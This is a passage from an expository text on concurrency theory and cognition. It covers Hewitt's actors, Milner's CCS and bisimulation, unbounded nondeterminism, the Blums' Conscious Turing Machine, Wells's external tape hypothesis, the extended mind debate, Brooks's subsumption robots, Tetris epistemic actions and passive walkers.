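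At every moment, a Turing machine has a complete state, which consists of its internal state, the contents of its tape and the position of its head. Hewitt holds that an actor system has no such global state, since some messages are still on their way and their arrival times are not yet determined. A mathematician could still list all the actors and undelivered messages, but no actor has access to that list, and it does not determine what happens next.

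Milner made communication basic in a different way. As Martin and colleagues report, he wanted an elementary model that "does for interaction what Turing's logical machines do for computation". In his Calculus of Communicating Systems (CCS), published in 1980, two processes communicate by a handshake, in which one sends on a channel at the same moment the other receives, so neither can complete the exchange alone. Milner built complex processes out of simple ones with a few operations.

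| Expression | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| a.P | Does the action a, then behaves like P |
| P + Q | Behaves like P or like Q |
| P \| Q | Runs P and Q side by side |

In CCS the channels between processes are fixed. Milner's later pi-calculus lets processes send each other the names of channels, so a process can gain a link to another that it could not reach before. It can be used to model, for instance, a mobile phone that loses contact with one mast and connects to the next. Actors could already do something similar by sending addresses, and Hewitt says that Milner built on the actor model here.

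### Two vending machines

Milner used vending machines to explain when two processes behave in the same way. Suppose that two machines, Late and Early, each take a coin, supply one drink and stop. Late lets the customer choose the drink after paying. Early selects the drink when the coin goes in, without any visible sign, and then only one of its buttons works.

Late = coin.(tea + coffee)

Early = coin.tea + coin.coffee

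Both machines can produce the same two sequences of events, "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee". Their input-output descriptions also match, since each turns a coin into tea or coffee. But a customer who wants tea can always get it from Late, whereas Early sometimes takes the coin and then does not respond to the tea button. The machines differ in what can happen after the coin goes in, which an input-output function does not record.

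Bisimulation takes account of it. A bisimulation is a relation R between the states of two systems. Whenever R relates a state p to a state q, it must meet two conditions:

- If p can do an action and become p′, then q can do the same action and become some q′ that R relates to p′.
- If q can do an action and become q′, then p can do the same action and become some p′ that R relates to q′.

Two systems are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates their starting states. Suppose Early takes a coin and enters the state in which it offers only tea. Late can match this step by taking a coin, but it then offers both drinks. Late can next supply coffee, which Early cannot match. Late had only one way to take the coin, so the machines are not bisimilar.

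Bisimulation still ignores many differences in construction. Suppose that a third machine has two coin mechanisms, and that either of them leads to a state offering both drinks. This machine has more internal states than Late, but it is bisimilar to it, because each can match the other whichever mechanism takes the coin. Martin and colleagues credit Milner with showing that for interactive systems this is the right kind of comparison, and that comparing sets of possible sequences is not. (Scheutz has also used bisimulation in his account of how physical systems carry out computations.)

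Psychologists can run into the same problem as the vending machine's owner. One rat might decide which arm of a maze to enter as soon as it leaves the starting box, and another might decide at the fork. If both turn left half the time, a list of their routes will not distinguish them. An experimenter could find the difference by blocking one arm after the rat has set out. A theory that describes each rat only by a function from mazes to routes cannot predict the result of that experiment.

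### In either order, or at the same time

If two actions a and b don't communicate with each other, CCS treats running them side by side as equivalent to doing them in either order:

a | b = a.b + b.a

The interleaving law lets a theorist replace any concurrent system with a single process that does one thing at a time and sometimes has a choice of what to do next. The replacement may be very large. Two independent processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

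Other theorists think the law loses the information that a and b can happen at the same time. Petri nets, which Carl Adam Petri introduced in 1962, preserve this information. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions. A transition can occur when each of its input places holds a token. It then removes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place.

A cook has to boil rice and fry onions. If the kitchen has one burner, the net has one token for it, and each task takes the token and returns it at the end. With two burners, each task has its own token. In either kitchen, the cook can do the rice first or the onions first, so by the interleaving law the two kitchens are equivalent. But if each task takes ten minutes, dinner takes twenty minutes with one burner and ten with two.

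A supporter of interleaving can reply that cooking rice isn't a single action. If we divide it into starting and finishing, the onions can start in between with two burners but not with one, so the possible orders of events differ. The reply is right, but it means that the law depends on having found actions that nothing can interrupt, and it is far from obvious what those would be in a brain.

Hewitt objected that a transition in a Petri net removes tokens from several places at once, even if the places are far apart, and he doubted that this had a physical basis. According to relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about whether two distant events are simultaneous. But a defender of Petri's view can say instead that neither event influenced the other, and all observers will agree about that.

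Simultaneity may also matter to psychology. Petters and Jung mention the binding problem, the question of how we perceive the separate features of a thing as belonging together. Someone who sees a red square beside a green circle must match each colour to the right shape, and some models do this by running the processes for one object at the same moment. A description that gives only the order of events would omit the simultaneity that connects red with square in these models.

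### A counter with no upper limit

Hewitt claims that actors can perform computations that Turing machines cannot, and bases the claim on a counter, an actor whose count starts at 0. When the counter receives the message "go", it adds 1 to its count and sends itself another "go". When it receives "stop", it reports its count and ignores any later "go". Another actor starts the counter by sending it "go" and "stop" at the same time.

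The result depends on how many times the counter adds 1 before "stop" arrives. The actor model guarantees that every message will arrive but does not limit how long it takes. The counter therefore always reports a number and halts, but there is no upper limit on what that number could be. Theorists call this combination unbounded nondeterminism.

A nondeterministic Turing machine may have several rules for the same state and symbol, and can follow any of them. If every possible run of such a machine on a given input halts, the machine has only finitely many possible outcomes on that input. Hewitt quotes an informal proof of this that Gordon Plotkin gave in 1976. The possible runs form a tree, which branches wherever the machine has a choice. Each point has finitely many branches, because the machine has finitely many rules. If the tree were infinite, at least one branch from the starting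 point would lead to infinitely many further points, and so would at least one branch from the next point, and so on. Following these branches would give a run that never ends, but we assumed that every run halts. So the tree is finite, and so is the number of outcomes.

A nondeterministic Turing machine can produce any number the counter can. At each step, it either prints another 1 or stops. But one of its possible runs prints 1s forever, so it does not always halt.

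The counter's tree also has an endless branch, on which another "go" always arrives before "stop". Hewitt's model excludes this branch by guaranteeing that messages are delivered. This is a fairness assumption: a process cannot postpone an available step forever. If we assume that the Turing machine likewise cannot postpone halting forever, it also always halts and has no upper limit on its output. Without this assumption, the counter in the actor model might never halt.

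Hewitt's own paper contains evidence for this reply. It quotes William Clinger's 1981 analysis of a similar counter in Tony Hoare's language Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP). Hoare's original 1978 rules did not require a process to be fair in choosing between messages, so the program might run forever. Clinger points out that if the rules required fairness, the program would always halt, with no limit on its result.

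Edsger Dijkstra, another founder of the theory of concurrent programs, believed that nobody could implement unbounded nondeterminism. Hewitt replies that computers contain arbiters, circuits that decide which of two signals came first, and that an arbiter can take an unlimited time to settle when the signals are almost simultaneous. *Formalizing common sense for scalable inconsistency-robust information integration* (2008) adds that a server can store an email indefinitely before delivering it. These examples support the lack of a time limit, but the counter also requires every message to arrive eventually, and the email server is a poor example of that. Hewitt himself says that nobody can guarantee that a message will be received in a real actor system. Guaranteed delivery is better understood as an idealisation, like the Turing machine's endless tape. Programmers need it to prove that a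 server will eventually respond to every client.

Even with guaranteed delivery, the counter doesn't solve the halting problem. A program could take a number n from the counter and run some Turing machine for n steps. If that machine stops after 50 steps, the program will detect this only when n is at least 50. If the machine hasn't stopped after n steps, the run doesn't show whether it would stop later. No always-halting Turing machine can have the counter's full set of possible results, but a Turing machine could print any one of them.

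### What the pi-calculus can compute

In the 2004 paper that Cockshott and Michaelson criticise, Wegner and Eberbach also list the pi-calculus among the models that surpass Turing machines. Cockshott and Michaelson reply that the pi-calculus is a set of rules for rewriting strings of symbols, which an ordinary computer can apply. The programming language Pict is based on it. Since the pi-calculus can also express Church's system for defining computable functions, it can compute the same functions as a Turing machine.

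Wegner and Eberbach argued that the calculus goes further than the Turing machine because a process can copy itself without limit and so create an infinite array of processes. Cockshott and Michaelson answered that the copies are like the Turing machine's tape, because a calculation can use as much as it needs of either but has used only a finite amount at any moment.

They also argue that nobody could build a reliable network that carries out every pi-calculus process in parallel. Suppose process L offers to send on channel a or receive on channel b, while process R offers to send on b or receive on a. In the calculus, they will communicate on one of the two channels. If L and R run on separate machines, however, each may signal that it is ready to send and then detect the other's signal. If their rule is to switch to receiving, neither sends, and if it is to keep offering to send, both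 wait forever. L and R are mirror images, so any fixed rule has the same effect on both. A central arbiter could break the tie, but the system would then depend on one machine that handles requests one at a time.

Cockshott and Michaelson dismiss random choice as a solution because it would work only some of the time. But L and R could each toss a coin and exchange the results. If the coins differ, one combination selects channel a and the other selects channel b. If they match, L and R toss again. The chance of twenty matches in a row is less than one in a million. Their argument shows only that handshakes between distant processes require extra communication, not that they are impossible. The argument from interpretation is enough on its own to answer Wegner and Eberbach.

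Interpreting a system shows less about its behaviour than about the functions it computes. An interpreter for the vending machines has to resolve Early's choice, and if the result is always tea, the interpreter no longer behaves like Early. This may be why Milner was cautious. Martin and colleagues say he thought interaction was more expressive than a Turing machine but left open whether the two are equivalent.

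### Why there is no Church-Turing thesis for concurrency

In the 1930s, very different definitions of a calculable function turned out to define the same functions. Definitions of concurrent computation have not converged like this. Petters and Jung list some of the choices a designer has to make. Processes might communicate in pairs or through a shared medium. A message might remain until its recipient takes it, or disappear. A process that has sent a query might have to stop until it gets an answer. Processes might or might not be able to make new connections. Petters and Jung conclude that it has so far been impossible to compare the power of different approaches, and that the Church-Turing thesis cannot be used to determine whether CCS is as expressive as CSP.

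Theorists disagree about when two processes are equivalent. Suppose two vending machines each take a coin, drop a cup and then fill it with tea or coffee, without ever letting the customer choose. One machine selects the drink when it takes the coin, and the other when it drops the cup. No customer could tell them apart by using them, and they are equivalent in the usual theory of CSP. They are not bisimilar, however, because once the coin is taken, only one of them has already selected a drink. A psychologist who adopted one of these theories would have to decide whether the timing of an undetectable choice is a fact about the mind.

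Hewitt has proposed a counterpart to the Church-Turing thesis for concurrent computation, that actors can directly implement all physically possible computation. The Church-Turing thesis gained support because different definitions of computability turned out to agree. Hewitt's hypothesis doesn't yet have that kind of support, since many of his colleagues prefer models in which the sender and receiver synchronize to ones with no limit on how long a message takes to arrive.

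### The Conscious Turing Machine

The theoretical computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum have worked out a complete design for a mind made of parallel processes, called the Conscious Turing Machine. They took its basic plan from the psychologist Bernard Baars, who compared the mind to a theatre in which a huge audience of unconscious processes watches a small stage. They argue that such a machine would have experiences, but we can assess how it works without settling that question.

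In *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (Blum and Blum, 2024), the audience consists of 2<sup>24</sup> processors, or nearly 17 million. Some handle input from sensors, some control movement, and others specialise in different problems. At each tick of a central clock, every processor submits a chunk of information, but the stage has room for only one. A chunk contains the processor's address, the time, a short message and a number for the message's importance, which is positive for good news and negative for bad.

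The chunks compete in a knockout tournament with 24 rounds. In the simplest version, each chunk starts with an intensity equal to the size of its number, ignoring the sign. When chunks C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> meet, with intensities I<sub>1</sub> and I<sub>2</sub>, a random device makes C<sub>1</sub> the winner with probability

I<sub>1</sub> / (I<sub>1</sub> + I<sub>2</sub>)

The winner then adds the loser's intensity to its own and goes on to the next round.

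Suppose there are four chunks, with intensities 3, 1, 2 and 2. If the chunk with intensity 3 first meets the one with intensity 1, it wins with probability 3/4 and enters the final with intensity 4. The winner of the other match also has intensity 4, so the original chunk wins the final with probability 1/2. Its overall chance is 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. If it first meets a chunk with intensity 2, its overall chance is 3/5 × 5/8, which is again 3/8. The total intensity is 8, so in both cases its chance equals its share of the total. Blum and Blum prove that this always holds, so a processor's position in the tree doesn't affect its chunk's chance of winning.

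The Blums' first paper on the model, *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2020), also describes a deterministic competition, which they later rejected. If two chunks had unchanging intensities of 1,024 and 1,025, a deterministic competition would put the same one on the stage every time. With random matches, each would be there about half the time.

The winning chunk reaches every processor one tick after it reaches the stage. At ten ticks a second, a tournament takes 2.4 seconds, which is slow for a thought. The Blums therefore suggest that eight chunks could compete in each match, which would reduce the time to 0.8 seconds. A new tournament starts every tick, so the stage still receives a new chunk every tick.

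The Blums illustrate the process with someone who meets an acquaintance at a party and can't remember her name. One processor's question, "What's her name?", wins the competition, and all the processors receive it. One of them retrieves the fact that the two met in a neuroscience class. When that reaches the stage, it prompts another to retrieve the fact that she is interested in consciousness. A processor suggests that her name begins with S, and later another suggests T. An hour after the meeting, on the drive home, a processor finds "Tina" and submits it with great confidence. A learning procedure then lowers the importance that the processor behind the S gives its messages and raises it for the processor behind the T.

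Processors can also form direct links, which bypass the stage. The machine links two processors when it broadcasts their chunks one after the other. At first, a machine learning to ride a bicycle would send most of its messages through the stage. Once the relevant processors were linked, it could ride without using the stage until it came to an obstacle.

A single number in the competition can change the machine's behaviour without changing any of its processors. The Blums let the chance of winning depend on

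intensity + d × mood

where a chunk's mood starts as its original number, with its sign, and the moods of the chunks it defeats are added in the same way as their intensities. The constant d lies between −1 and 1. If d is 1, a chunk with the number −3 scores 3 − 3 = 0, while one with +3 scores 6, so bad news cannot reach the stage as long as there is any good news. The Blums compare this to mania, and the case where d is −1 to severe depression. This is an analogy rather than an explanation of either illness, but it shows what the design adds to a list of the processors' abilities.

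### How much of the Turing machine is left

Blum and Blum say that their model is "neither a Turing Machine nor a standard GW model", where GW stands for Baars's global workspace. Its processors are random-access machines, which can go straight to any item in memory, whereas a Turing machine must move along its tape. The Blums mainly borrowed Turing's aim of defining a complicated idea with a simple formal machine.

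However, the model can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't. It has a fixed number of processors and a finite lifetime, which the Blums set at 2<sup>34</sup> ticks, or about 68 years at eight ticks a second. Given a record of its sensor input and random choices, a Turing machine could simulate its history one processor at a time. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (Blum and Blum, 2021) explains that a program could generate the random choices from a short random seed, which would make the rest of the process deterministic.

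The Conscious Turing Machine also has a central clock. Each processor has its own faster clock, but the tournament advances one round at each tick of the central clock, and the broadcast reaches all the processors at the same time. Dodig-Crnkovic's *Significance of Models of Computation, from Turing Model to Natural Computation* reports that Sloman regards synchronised concurrent machines as equivalent to sequential ones, but thinks that a Turing machine cannot adequately model a system whose parts run at randomly varying relative speeds. By that standard, the Conscious Turing Machine is much closer to a Turing machine than an actor system is.

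The Blums' theorem depends on this clock. Without it, two chunks would usually arrive at a match at different times. If the first to arrive advanced immediately, fast processors would have an advantage, and a chunk's chance of reaching the stage would no longer depend only on its importance. If the first always waited for the second, one broken processor could block the tournament. The Blums compare their ticks to a brain rhythm of about ten cycles a second, but probably no rhythm synchronizes the whole brain this way. A version without the clock would be a more realistic model of a brain, but proving theorems about it would be much harder.

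The stage brings back some of the serial processing in Turing's model. However many processors are active, the stage broadcasts one chunk at a time, much as Turing's clerk attends to one small part of the page. The main difference is that the next chunk depends on chance and on what millions of processors submit, rather than on a single table of rules.

### Behaviour that may not repeat

The Conscious Turing Machine produces a stream of broadcasts and movements until its lifetime ends. It never delivers a final output, so we cannot judge it by checking its answer. An engineer can instead ask whether it always has some property, such as responding to an obstacle within a second. This is harder to establish, because the property must hold for every order in which events might occur.

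Concurrency also complicates Cockshott and Michaelson's replay, in which an identical computer receives a recording of the original keystrokes. If the computer contains processes without a common clock, the same keystrokes may lead to different results, because internal messages can arrive in a different order. To repeat the history exactly, the recording must also include the order in which those messages arrived. Programmers encounter this problem when a fault appears once in a thousand runs and does not recur when they try to reproduce it.

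This makes psychological theories harder to test. If a volunteer answers the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday, a psychologist with a deterministic theory has to attribute the change to a difference in the volunteer's memory, mood or surroundings. A psychologist with a concurrent theory can say that the same processes happened to finish in a different order. That may be true, but it also makes a failed prediction easy to excuse. The Blums' model is less vulnerable to this problem because it gives each chunk a definite probability of reaching the stage, which experimenters could in principle compare with how often people report a thought. Actors and CCS specify only which orders are possible, so a psychologist who used them would have to add a theory of how likely each order is.

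## Using the environment as memory and as a model of itself

In the Blums' model, all the processing happens inside the machine, and its surroundings supply only input. Other theorists give the surroundings a larger role. Herbert Simon suggested this in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) with the example of an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path is full of turns because pebbles and steep patches of sand are in its way, though someone who saw only the path might think the ant had worked out an elaborate route. A rule such as "head for the nest, and turn aside when something blocks the way" could produce the whole path, and on a sheet of glass it would produce a straight line. Simon thought that people are fairly simple too, and that much of the complexity of their behaviour comes from their surroundings, in which he included the contents of their memories.

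Long multiplication uses paper as memory. To multiply 47 by 36, most people write down 47 × 6 = 282, write 47 × 30 = 1410 underneath, and add the columns to get 1692. At each step they need to remember only a fact from the times table, perhaps a digit to carry, and a rule about where to write next.

In the ant's case, the computation is easy to locate. The ant follows the rule, and the beach supplies the input but stores nothing for the ant. But the person multiplying writes 282 in order to read it again later, so the paper does the job that memory does when someone multiplies in their head. If we took the sheet away after the first line, the person would still know the times table and the method but would probably have to start again.

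### The tape outside the head

Turing modelled his machine on a clerk who uses paper in this way. In *The External Tape Hypothesis*, Andrew Wells argues that the theorists who adopted the model put the tape inside the head. They supposed that the senses turn light and sound into symbols on this inner tape, where all thinking takes place. Wells thinks they were copying the digital computer rather than the Turing machine. The early electronic computer ENIAC spent much of its time idle because it had a tiny memory and data arrived slowly. Later designers therefore tried to load the program and data together, so the machine could finish without outside help.

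In his external tape hypothesis, Wells puts the tape of a Turing machine back in the environment. He proposes that the brain and body are the machine's control, which has a finite number of states, and that selected parts of the environment are its tape. The control and the tape form a Turing machine only when combined.

If a Turing machine's tape is part of the world, the machine is always in contact with the world, because it starts every step by reading something outside its control unit. The usual complaint that Turing machines describe a thinker cut off from the world then applies only to theories that put the tape in the head.

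Turing's wording in 1936 supports Wells. Dresner, in *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior*, points out that Turing called the tape "the analogue of paper" and justified his definitions by saying that human memory is limited. The tape has no limit, so it can't be what he meant by memory. Turing placed memory in the machine's states, and said that by changing state the machine can "effectively remember" symbols it has scanned. But Dresner also finds that Turing no longer treated memory and computation as public after the mid-1940s. A model of rote work on paper also does not necessarily describe how people think without paper.

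Wells illustrates this kind of memory with a machine that checks whether brackets match. It moves right until it finds a closing bracket, crosses it out, and enters a new state in which it moves left to look for an opening one. The new state preserves the fact that the machine has found a closing bracket, though it contains no copy of a bracket. Similarly, a pedestrian who has to turn left at the first traffic lights can stay in one state of mind while walking past side streets and roundabouts, and change state on reaching the lights. Wells therefore thinks that internal states mainly register the world rather than represent it.

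The hypothesis also makes two features of Turing machines easier to accept. The endless tape is less of a problem because a person can usually get another notebook, and the slow movement along the tape resembles walking to a filing cabinet.

The main difficulty with treating the environment as a tape is that a tape changes only when the machine writes on it. Paper usually stays as it was left too, but a street changes on its own. Wells admits that objects don't behave like symbols on a tape, and says that rival theories have difficulties here as well. This is a weak reply, because a theorist who puts the tape inside the head has to explain forgetting, whereas Wells has to explain how a tape could include objects that move on their own, such as buses. The external tape gives the Turing machine an environment, but a driver needs the kind of interaction that Wegner described, in which input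 arrives whether or not the machine is ready for it.

A Turing machine also has a finite alphabet, but there seems to be no limit to what a person can read as a "3". Wells discusses Robert Kirk's examples of a vapour trail and a pattern of stones in the desert. Wells suggests that these are composites of a smaller set of basic symbols, much as a universal machine can use a few symbols to encode another machine's larger alphabet. If so, psychologists would have to find the basic set.

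Wells later developed the hypothesis in a book, under the name "ecological functionalism". Susan Blackmore welcomed the approach in *Conjure a sheep out of thin air* (Times Higher Education, 2006), but complained that Wells hardly related it to similar work by others, such as the philosopher Andy Clark.

### Computations that cross the skin

Robert Wilson (1994), in *Wide Computationalism*, also concluded that computations can include parts of the environment, but his argument doesn't depend on the details of Turing machines. He was replying to philosophers who used computationalism to defend individualism, the view that psychologists should classify mental states only by what depends on the physical state of the individual. Their argument runs as follows:

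1. Psychology classifies mental states and processes only as computational ones.
2. An individual's computational states and processes depend only on the intrinsic physical states of that individual.
3. Therefore, psychology classifies only states and processes that depend on the intrinsic physical states of the individual.

Wilson rejects the second premise. A computing system might include things outside the individual, and its states would then depend on those things as well. Wide computationalism is the view that some of the systems psychologists study are like this. Wilson accepts that others are entirely inside the individual.

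Frances Egan defended the second premise by arguing that exact physical duplicates must also be computational duplicates. Suppose two physically identical people are halfway through multiplying 47 by 36 on paper. A smudge has turned the 282 on one sheet into 232, and neither person has looked at their sheet since. The two computing systems are duplicates if they end at the skin, but not if they include the sheets. Wilson replies that Egan's argument supports individualism only if we have already decided to leave out the sheet.

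Gabriel Segal, more cautiously, allowed that a system larger than a person might compute, but thought that people and their environments are not in fact integrated enough to form such a system. His objection makes the dispute partly empirical, and Wilson tries to settle it with examples from psychology.

Multiplication is a good example because the person writes symbols and later reads them back, using the same rules for both. Wilson also cites a weaker example, a theory of vision that breaks any scene down into gratings. These are patterns of light and dark stripes, each with a spatial frequency, contrast, orientation and phase. Wilson thinks the computation can begin in the scene because the theory formally describes both the scene and the processing. But describing an input formally doesn't make it part of the system that processes it. For example, we could describe the coins that go into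 a vending machine just as precisely, and they still wouldn't be part of the machine.

Kersten (2020), in *Wide Computation*, objects that Wilson's account would also count the weather and breathing as computing, and replaces it with a stricter one from Piccinini. It has three conditions. The system must be a mechanism whose parts work together to perform some function. It must turn inputs into outputs according to a rule. And it must do this by manipulating states that could exist in different materials, as a 1 can be a mark on paper or a voltage. None of these conditions requires all the parts to be inside one body.

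Kersten's main example is a bat, which detects objects by making sounds and listening to the echoes. To locate something above or below it, the bat relies on the shape of its ear, which filters the echoes before the brain processes them. Kersten concludes that the sound, the ear and the brain form one mechanism, and he makes a similar claim about a blind person exploring with a cane. The ear's filtering may well be computation outside the brain, but only the sound is outside the bat. Since the bat doesn't use the sound to store intermediate results, multiplication on paper is still the clearer example of using the environment as memory.

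### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (1998), by Clark and David Chalmers, makes the bolder claim that a person's beliefs can be partly outside the head. Its best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the entry plays the same role for him as a stored memory does for other people. They rely on the principle that if we would call a process cognitive when it happened in the head, we should also call it cognitive when it happens outside.

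Wilson later described wide computationalism as a forerunner of the extended mind thesis, but neither view requires the other. Someone could accept that Otto's belief is partly in his notebook without thinking that minds compute, or accept that a person and a sheet of paper together compute a product without thinking that any of the person's beliefs are on the paper.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa (2001) defend the common-sense view that pencil and paper let us work around the limits of abilities that stay in the brain. They argue that something isn't part of a cognitive process just because it is causally connected to it, however closely. The kidneys can filter blood only while the heart pumps it, but the heart does no filtering. Similarly, a person might depend on a notebook at every step without any of the thinking taking place in it.

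Clark and Chalmers can reply that they never relied on causal connection alone. Otto's notebook counts because he always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts what it contains, whereas a library book he consulted once would not. But this reply works only if playing the role of a memory is enough to be one. Adams and Aizawa can point out that human memory has features that notebooks lack, such as a tendency to retain the first and last items on a list better than the middle ones.

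Kersten uses a test from the philosopher Carl Craver, under which something belongs to a mechanism if it is part of the whole and if changing either one changes the other. The sheet of paper meets the second condition, since altering a digit on it changes the answer, and multiplying different numbers changes what is written on it. But the first condition requires us to know already that the sheet is a part, which is what Adams and Aizawa dispute.

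Their objection is more serious for the extended mind than for wide computationalism. A Turing machine's tape is part of its computation, not merely connected to it, because the rules specify how the machine reads and changes the symbols on the tape. The sheet of paper plays the same role in long multiplication. Adams and Aizawa could accept this and still say that only the part in the head is cognition. They would then need to explain what separates cognition from other computation, and computationalism alone does not explain this.

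### Robots that consult the world

Paper works as memory because it stays as we left it, but surroundings that change can also be useful because they are always up to date. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed robots around this fact in the 1980s. Wells reports that one of Brooks's guiding principles was that the world can and must serve as its own model.

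Robot builders had usually kept planning separate from acting, the division that Agre criticised, and had the robot plan its route in a model of the room built from its sensor readings. Brooks's alternative, the subsumption architecture, has no central model or planner. It consists of layers, each of which links sensing to action and adds a new kind of behaviour. The layers are networks of small finite-state machines that run at the same time and send each other short messages. A robot called Allen had three layers:

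| Layer | What it did |
|---|---|
| Avoid | Treated each sonar echo as a push away from an object, stronger when the object was closer, and moved in the direction of the combined push. It also stopped the robot if something was directly ahead. |
| Wander | Chose a new random direction about every ten seconds. |
| Explore | Used sonar to find a distant place and steered towards it, measuring progress from the turning of the wheels. |

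With only the lowest layer running, Allen stayed in the middle of a room until someone came near, then moved away. The wander layer added its random direction to the pushes from nearby objects, so the robot still avoided them. The explore layer temporarily replaced the random direction with one of its own. The lower layers kept working as before, so Brooks could test each layer before adding the next. If the explore layer failed, Allen could still wander without hitting anything.

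Jonathan Connell, who worked with Brooks, built a robot called Herbert that wandered around offices collecting empty drinks cans. Its parts coordinated their actions mostly through the world. For example, the arm began to reach when its controller detected that the wheels had stopped, without any message from the part that drove them. The hand closed whenever something interrupted a beam of infrared light between its fingers, so the arm didn't have to send it a message when a can was in position.

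These robots kept some internal records. Allen, for example, had to track how far it had travelled. But they had no general description of their surroundings that every part could consult. They were a little like Simon's ant, whose rule works because the beach supplies the details.

In *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh accepted that this approach could produce a good deal of behaviour but denied that adding more layers of the same kind would lead to human intelligence. The approach works when a creature can tell what to do next from what it currently perceives, but current perception is not enough to predict what another person will do, prepare for a danger that is out of sight, follow a new recipe or work out how many sheets of paper will wrap a parcel. Kirsh argued that such activities need concepts, which let a creature recognise the same thing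 in different circumstances and combine what it knows in new ways.

Maja Matarić's Toto, a later robot from Brooks's laboratory, is a partial answer to Kirsh. It recorded landmarks as it moved and could return to one that was out of sight. The record was spread over many small processes, so Toto still had no central planner. But it had a map, which suggests that Kirsh was right about the need for more than current perception.

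### Turning pieces in Tetris

In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) found evidence against the classical picture of thinking first and acting afterwards. They studied the video game Tetris, in which shapes made of four squares fall one at a time and the player tries to fit them together into complete rows. Each key press turns the falling piece by 90 degrees, moves it one column sideways or drops it. The game gets faster as the score rises, so wasted moves should hurt the player's performance.

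Kirsh and Maglio built a program, RoboTetris, that follows the classical order. It identifies the piece, chooses where to put it, works out the key presses and makes them. If a piece has four orientations and appears in a random one, it should need 0, 1, 2 or 3 turns, or 1.5 on average. Human players turned such pieces more than that. They sometimes began turning a piece within a tenth of a second of its appearance, when most of it was still hidden and they could hardly have chosen where to put it.

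Kirsh and Maglio explain the extra turns as epistemic actions, which a person performs to make thinking faster, easier or more reliable. Turning a piece on the screen, for instance, could save the player from imagining it turned. Pragmatic actions, by contrast, bring the person physically closer to a goal.

They report that a player can rotate a piece 90 degrees on the screen in as little as 100 milliseconds, and estimate that rotating it mentally takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. The estimate comes from a pilot study in which three players judged whether two shapes at different angles were the same or mirror images. The larger the angle between the shapes, the longer the players took. Even if choosing the right key takes another 200 milliseconds, rotating the piece on the screen seems much faster.

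The real difference is probably smaller, because the pilot study measured the whole time a player took to look at the shapes, compare them and press a button. This took more than half a second even when the shapes were at the same angle, so mental rotation can account for only part of the longer times. Besides saving time, turning the piece on the screen means the player doesn't have to hold an image of it in mind while comparing it with the gaps below.

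Two other findings give stronger evidence for epistemic action because they don't depend on the estimate. As a piece enters the screen, its visible part may fit several shapes. Players were more likely to turn a piece then if neither the visible part nor its column revealed which shape it was. Turning it showed the rest of it 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. When the column revealed the shape, players turned the piece no more often than one whose visible part fit only one shape. Yet no player reported noticing that different shapes start in different columns.

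In about 1 per cent of drops, players also moved the piece to the side wall and back first, apparently to check its position by counting the columns. Intermediate players dropped pieces from an average height of about 13 squares, but from about 19 after this check. Advanced players and experts also dropped pieces from higher up after checking. The check is most useful at these heights because the column is harder to judge. Since the check can return the piece to its original column, a theory based only on the positions of the pieces would count these moves as wasted. Kirsh and Maglio conclude that a theory of planning must also include what the player has learned.

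Maglio and Kirsh found in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* that players undo a larger proportion of their moves as they improve, although other researchers have questioned whether epistemic actions become more common with expertise. If they do, part of becoming an expert is learning when acting takes less effort than thinking.

None of this shows that the screen is part of the player's mind. Robert Rupert, whose argument Kersten discusses, holds that we can explain such cases by saying that cognition uses the environment, without counting the environment as part of cognition. Kersten replies that the better explanation is the one that reveals more about the mechanism's parts and what they do. But Rupert can describe the keys, the screen and their effects on the player in as much detail as Kersten can, so the Tetris results don't decide between their views.

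### Desks, delays and distant cities

If a computation can include things outside the body, we need a way to decide which ones. Wells counts only "selected aspects" of the environment as the tape. We might leave out the desk and the lamp because the person multiplying doesn't read or write symbols on them, but a colleague who checks each line is a harder case. The system lasts only while the person is working. Kersten quotes the psychologist Margaret Wilson's worry that such temporary systems are a poor basis for a science that looks for general principles. People can also form part of a computer's processing, which Smart, Hall and Boniface discuss in *Extended Computation* as "wide computationalism in reverse".

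Explanations of this kind also depend on particular surroundings. Turning a Tetris piece on the screen to see how it fits is worthwhile because the key works immediately and always has the same effect. If the screen responded a second late, players would probably turn more pieces in their heads. Someone using an abacus goes through different steps from someone using paper, even if their brains are alike. Wide computationalists, like classical ones, can hope to describe a mental skill without mentioning what the brain is made of, but they may also have to describe the equipment a person uses.

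Thinking about absent things is a harder problem. Someone in Oslo can consider moving to Lisbon without seeing any part of it. Wells recognises that a Turing machine's control seems unable to plan, because it responds only to its current state and the scanned symbol. He replies that the brain has so many possible states that its responses can depend on input in very complicated ways and over long periods. He estimates that ten billion neurons, each either on or off, have about 10<sup>30</sup> possible states, but a hundred neurons would have that many, and the number for ten billion has about three billion digits. However many states there are, their number doesn't explain how any of them could be about Lisbon.

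Wells's other reply is that people gradually form inner versions of sequences of events, which can later run without the events that first caused them. This is more promising, but he concedes that it gives inner symbols a limited place, so part of the tape must be in the head. Similarly, after enough practice, many people who learn to calculate on an abacus can work on an imagined one, often still moving their fingers.

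## Whether bodies and continuous dynamics compute

The paper used for long multiplication holds symbols, so it is fairly easy to count as part of a computation. A leg holds no symbols, but its length, weight and springiness can also reduce the work a brain has to do. Some researchers conclude from this that legs compute, while others conclude that animals can do a great deal without computing.

### Walking without a controller

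A passive walker is a set of jointed legs that walks down a gentle slope without a motor, sensor or computer. After a small push, the legs swing forward in turn under their own weight. The walker loses a little energy each time a foot hits the ground, and the descent replaces it. Whether it walks or falls over depends on the lengths and weights of its parts and the shape of its feet.

Inventors have made toys like this since at least 1888. In the late 1980s Tad McGeer, an aeronautical engineer, began to study them seriously. The Wright brothers had mastered gliding before they added an engine, and McGeer thought robot builders should master unpowered walking first. He built a machine with knees, and with two pairs of legs so that it couldn't fall sideways. Seen from the side, it walked very much like a person.

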